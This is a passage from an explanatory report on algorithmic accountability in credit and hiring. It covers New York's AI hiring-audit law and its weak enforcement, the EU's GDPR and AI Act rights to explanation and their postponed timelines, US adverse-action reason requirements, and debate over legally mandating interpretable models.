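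New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The city's consumer department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

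New York's audit law has made public some selection rates that would otherwise have stayed private. Its effect on the fairness of hiring is unknown because the studies and the state's review measured compliance, not who got jobs. An audit law needs someone other than the employer to decide which tools it covers and to look for employers who don't comply, and New York's had little of either.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

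An audit examines how a system behaves across many people, while a refused applicant wants to know about one decision. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision.

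The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that argument in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, not merely hand over an algorithm, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could also be appropriate to give the customer a counterfactual, explaining how far different data would have led to a different result.

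The ruling therefore requires an explanation that the applicant can understand and that describes what the system actually did. Neither a readable model nor a standard attribution provides this by itself. A lender that uses a points score has to explain the score rather than just send it to the applicant, and a lender that uses a neural network can't substitute an account that is merely plausible. If a firm says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

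This right covers decisions that a computer makes on its own. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can be such a decision if the score plays a determining role in what the lender does. The right still doesn't cover many decisions in which officials or loan officers have real discretion.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Under the current text, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk as *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. They can do so when the decision was made using the system's output and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The right applies even if a human made the final choice, but only where other EU law doesn't already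 provide it.

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that a company can avoid having to give an explanation under Article 86 by arguing that its system is not high-risk because it only prepares material for a human decision. As in New York, the organisation that would bear the duty is the first to judge whether it applies.

The AI Act also contains duties for designers. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly, and to come with instructions. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to overreliance and being able to override them. Neither article requires a model that is interpretable by design, so a neural network with good documentation and suitable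 tools might comply.

These duties were due to apply to credit scoring and hiring tools from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| EU rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to information about automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of individual decisions | Since 2 August 2026 |
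| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: uses such as credit scoring and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers only the part of the act on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different part, but the postponed part includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk. As of December 2026, a refused applicant therefore has a right that depends on a definition that doesn't yet apply, and the amended law doesn't explain how the right works in the meantime. A lender could plausibly argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

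Outside the public sector, the act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their developers significantly change their design afterwards. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, in Tech Policy Press, reports critics' concern about this gap. A lender that launches a neural network in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the design duties, and perhaps Article 86 too, since the exemption refers to the whole regulation. The GDPR would still apply to the lender's automated decisions.

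Two other changes make audits easier. Since July 2026, companies that develop or use AI may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, even if their system is not high-risk. DUO's auditors lacked such data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rule does not require companies to look for bias. The EU's AI Office can also order access to the systems it supervises, demand explanations and appoint outside auditors. Its powers mainly cover products that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, and AI systems within very large online platforms, so they would not normally reach a bank's own credit model.

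### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an application to state their specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which puts the act into effect, stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and lenders whose models are too complicated to explain are not exempt.

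The required explanation is short. Official guidance on the regulation says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how a factor counted against someone. A letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently or how much longer they would have to stay.

Under the guidance, a lender can also choose the reasons from a points score in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, more points are better.

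| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Credit history | 12 | 20 | 21 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is on credit history (8 points) when compared with people who just passed, and on income (12 points) when compared with everyone. Both letters would describe the score truthfully, but one would lead the applicant to work on credit history and the other on income. A readable model shares this problem with SHAP values, which also depend on the choice of baseline, but it lets the lender calculate both answers exactly and see that they differ.

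The American rule gives nearly every refused applicant something to check, whether or not a person was involved in the decision. The European ruling covers fewer decisions but requires a fuller account of each. John-Mathews's experiment with imagined loan refusals suggests that the counterfactual proposed by the European court is more useful than a list of factors for helping people make a better application.

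### Does a readable design make audits cheaper or more reliable?

No published study seems to have directly measured whether readable models help auditors, for example by timing how long auditors take to find the same fault in a readable model and in a black box. Existing cases suggest that it depends on what the auditor is looking for.

A readable design helps an auditor most in checking how the model treats particular inputs. A score with three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible cases, and an auditor can check them all by hand. With 300 such inputs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, so the auditor has to sample and may miss the ones that matter. The auditor can also easily reproduce a decision from three years ago if the lender kept the score and the applicant's file. As the pneumonia case showed, someone reading a model's curves doesn't have to guess in advance which input to test.

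Whether a tool was designed to be understandable makes almost no difference to an audit like New York's, because the auditor needs only the tool's decisions and the applicants' race and sex. The health-care model predicted the wrong outcome, and DUO's profile used innocent-looking facts that were related to migration background. Design made little difference to either fault. DUO used its profile for about eleven years, although each rule was simple enough to discuss in a meeting. The profile's simplicity did not make people suspicious, though it may have made the investigation easier once they were.

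A readable model can take less work to inspect, but inspecting the model is only part of an audit. Auditors still have to obtain records, find out who belongs to which group and establish what happened to people afterwards. A lender that saved money on inspection and skipped these other tasks could miss the most serious faults.

### Should the law require interpretable models?

Some people want lawmakers to go further and regulate the kind of model organisations use. In November 2026, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril argued that lawmakers could require interpretable models, at least wherever these perform as well as black boxes. *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes his argument with approval. His proposal extends Rudin's earlier suggestion, which was limited to certain high-stakes decisions.

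Kayser-Bril sees the obstacle as commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. This is partly right, since COMPAS's owner would struggle to charge for a three-line rule list that anyone could copy. But FICO has sold credit scores based on logistic regression for decades while keeping the details secret. Companies can make money from simple models, so a law requiring such models would also have to require disclosure to help the public.

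He also repeats Rudin's argument that nobody can reliably explain a black box. That argument is too strong to base a law on, because it doesn't apply to confirmed counterfactuals. The better argument is that an applicant shouldn't have to depend on the lender running the right tests on the network when an equally accurate model would have made the same information visible.

"Equally well" is the hardest part to write into law. A small lender with 1,000 test cases could not detect a difference as small as TabArena's average gap between additive models and boosted trees, so its models would count as equal and it would have to use the readable one. A large bank with a million cases could detect the difference and keep its black box. To treat both the same way, lawmakers would have to set a margin in advance, such as 0.01 of AUC, and accept that the duty might sometimes reduce accuracy a little.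 For a large lender, even a small reduction could mean more defaults or more refusals of people who would have repaid.

A law requiring interpretable models would have to define "interpretable". Otherwise, a company could comply by using a huge decision tree or an additive model with thousands of terms, without helping anyone. A limit on size would be easy to enforce but crude. Requiring a test with the intended users would serve the law's purpose better. However, regulators would need an agreed test, and researchers seldom run such tests.

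Another objection is that the duty may not achieve what its supporters expect. In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's weights didn't help people correct its mistakes. The duty is more likely to help refused applicants, who could learn what would change the result, and analysts who search a model for faults before release.

The proposal therefore makes most sense for decisions about individuals that rest on a modest number of recorded facts, such as decisions about credit and welfare benefits. The loss of accuracy is usually small in these cases, and people need reasons they can check. The proposal makes much less sense for reading X-rays or generating text, where fully readable models rarely perform as well as other models.

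Rudin's milder proposal, a duty to report how well interpretable methods perform, would not ban anything. To guard against half-hearted attempts, a regulator could hold back some of the lender's records and invite outside teams to build a readable model from the rest. If a team's model came within the margin, the lender would have to justify keeping its black box. This would be expensive, and the records would need strong privacy protection, so it would suit a few widely used systems better than the models of every small lender.
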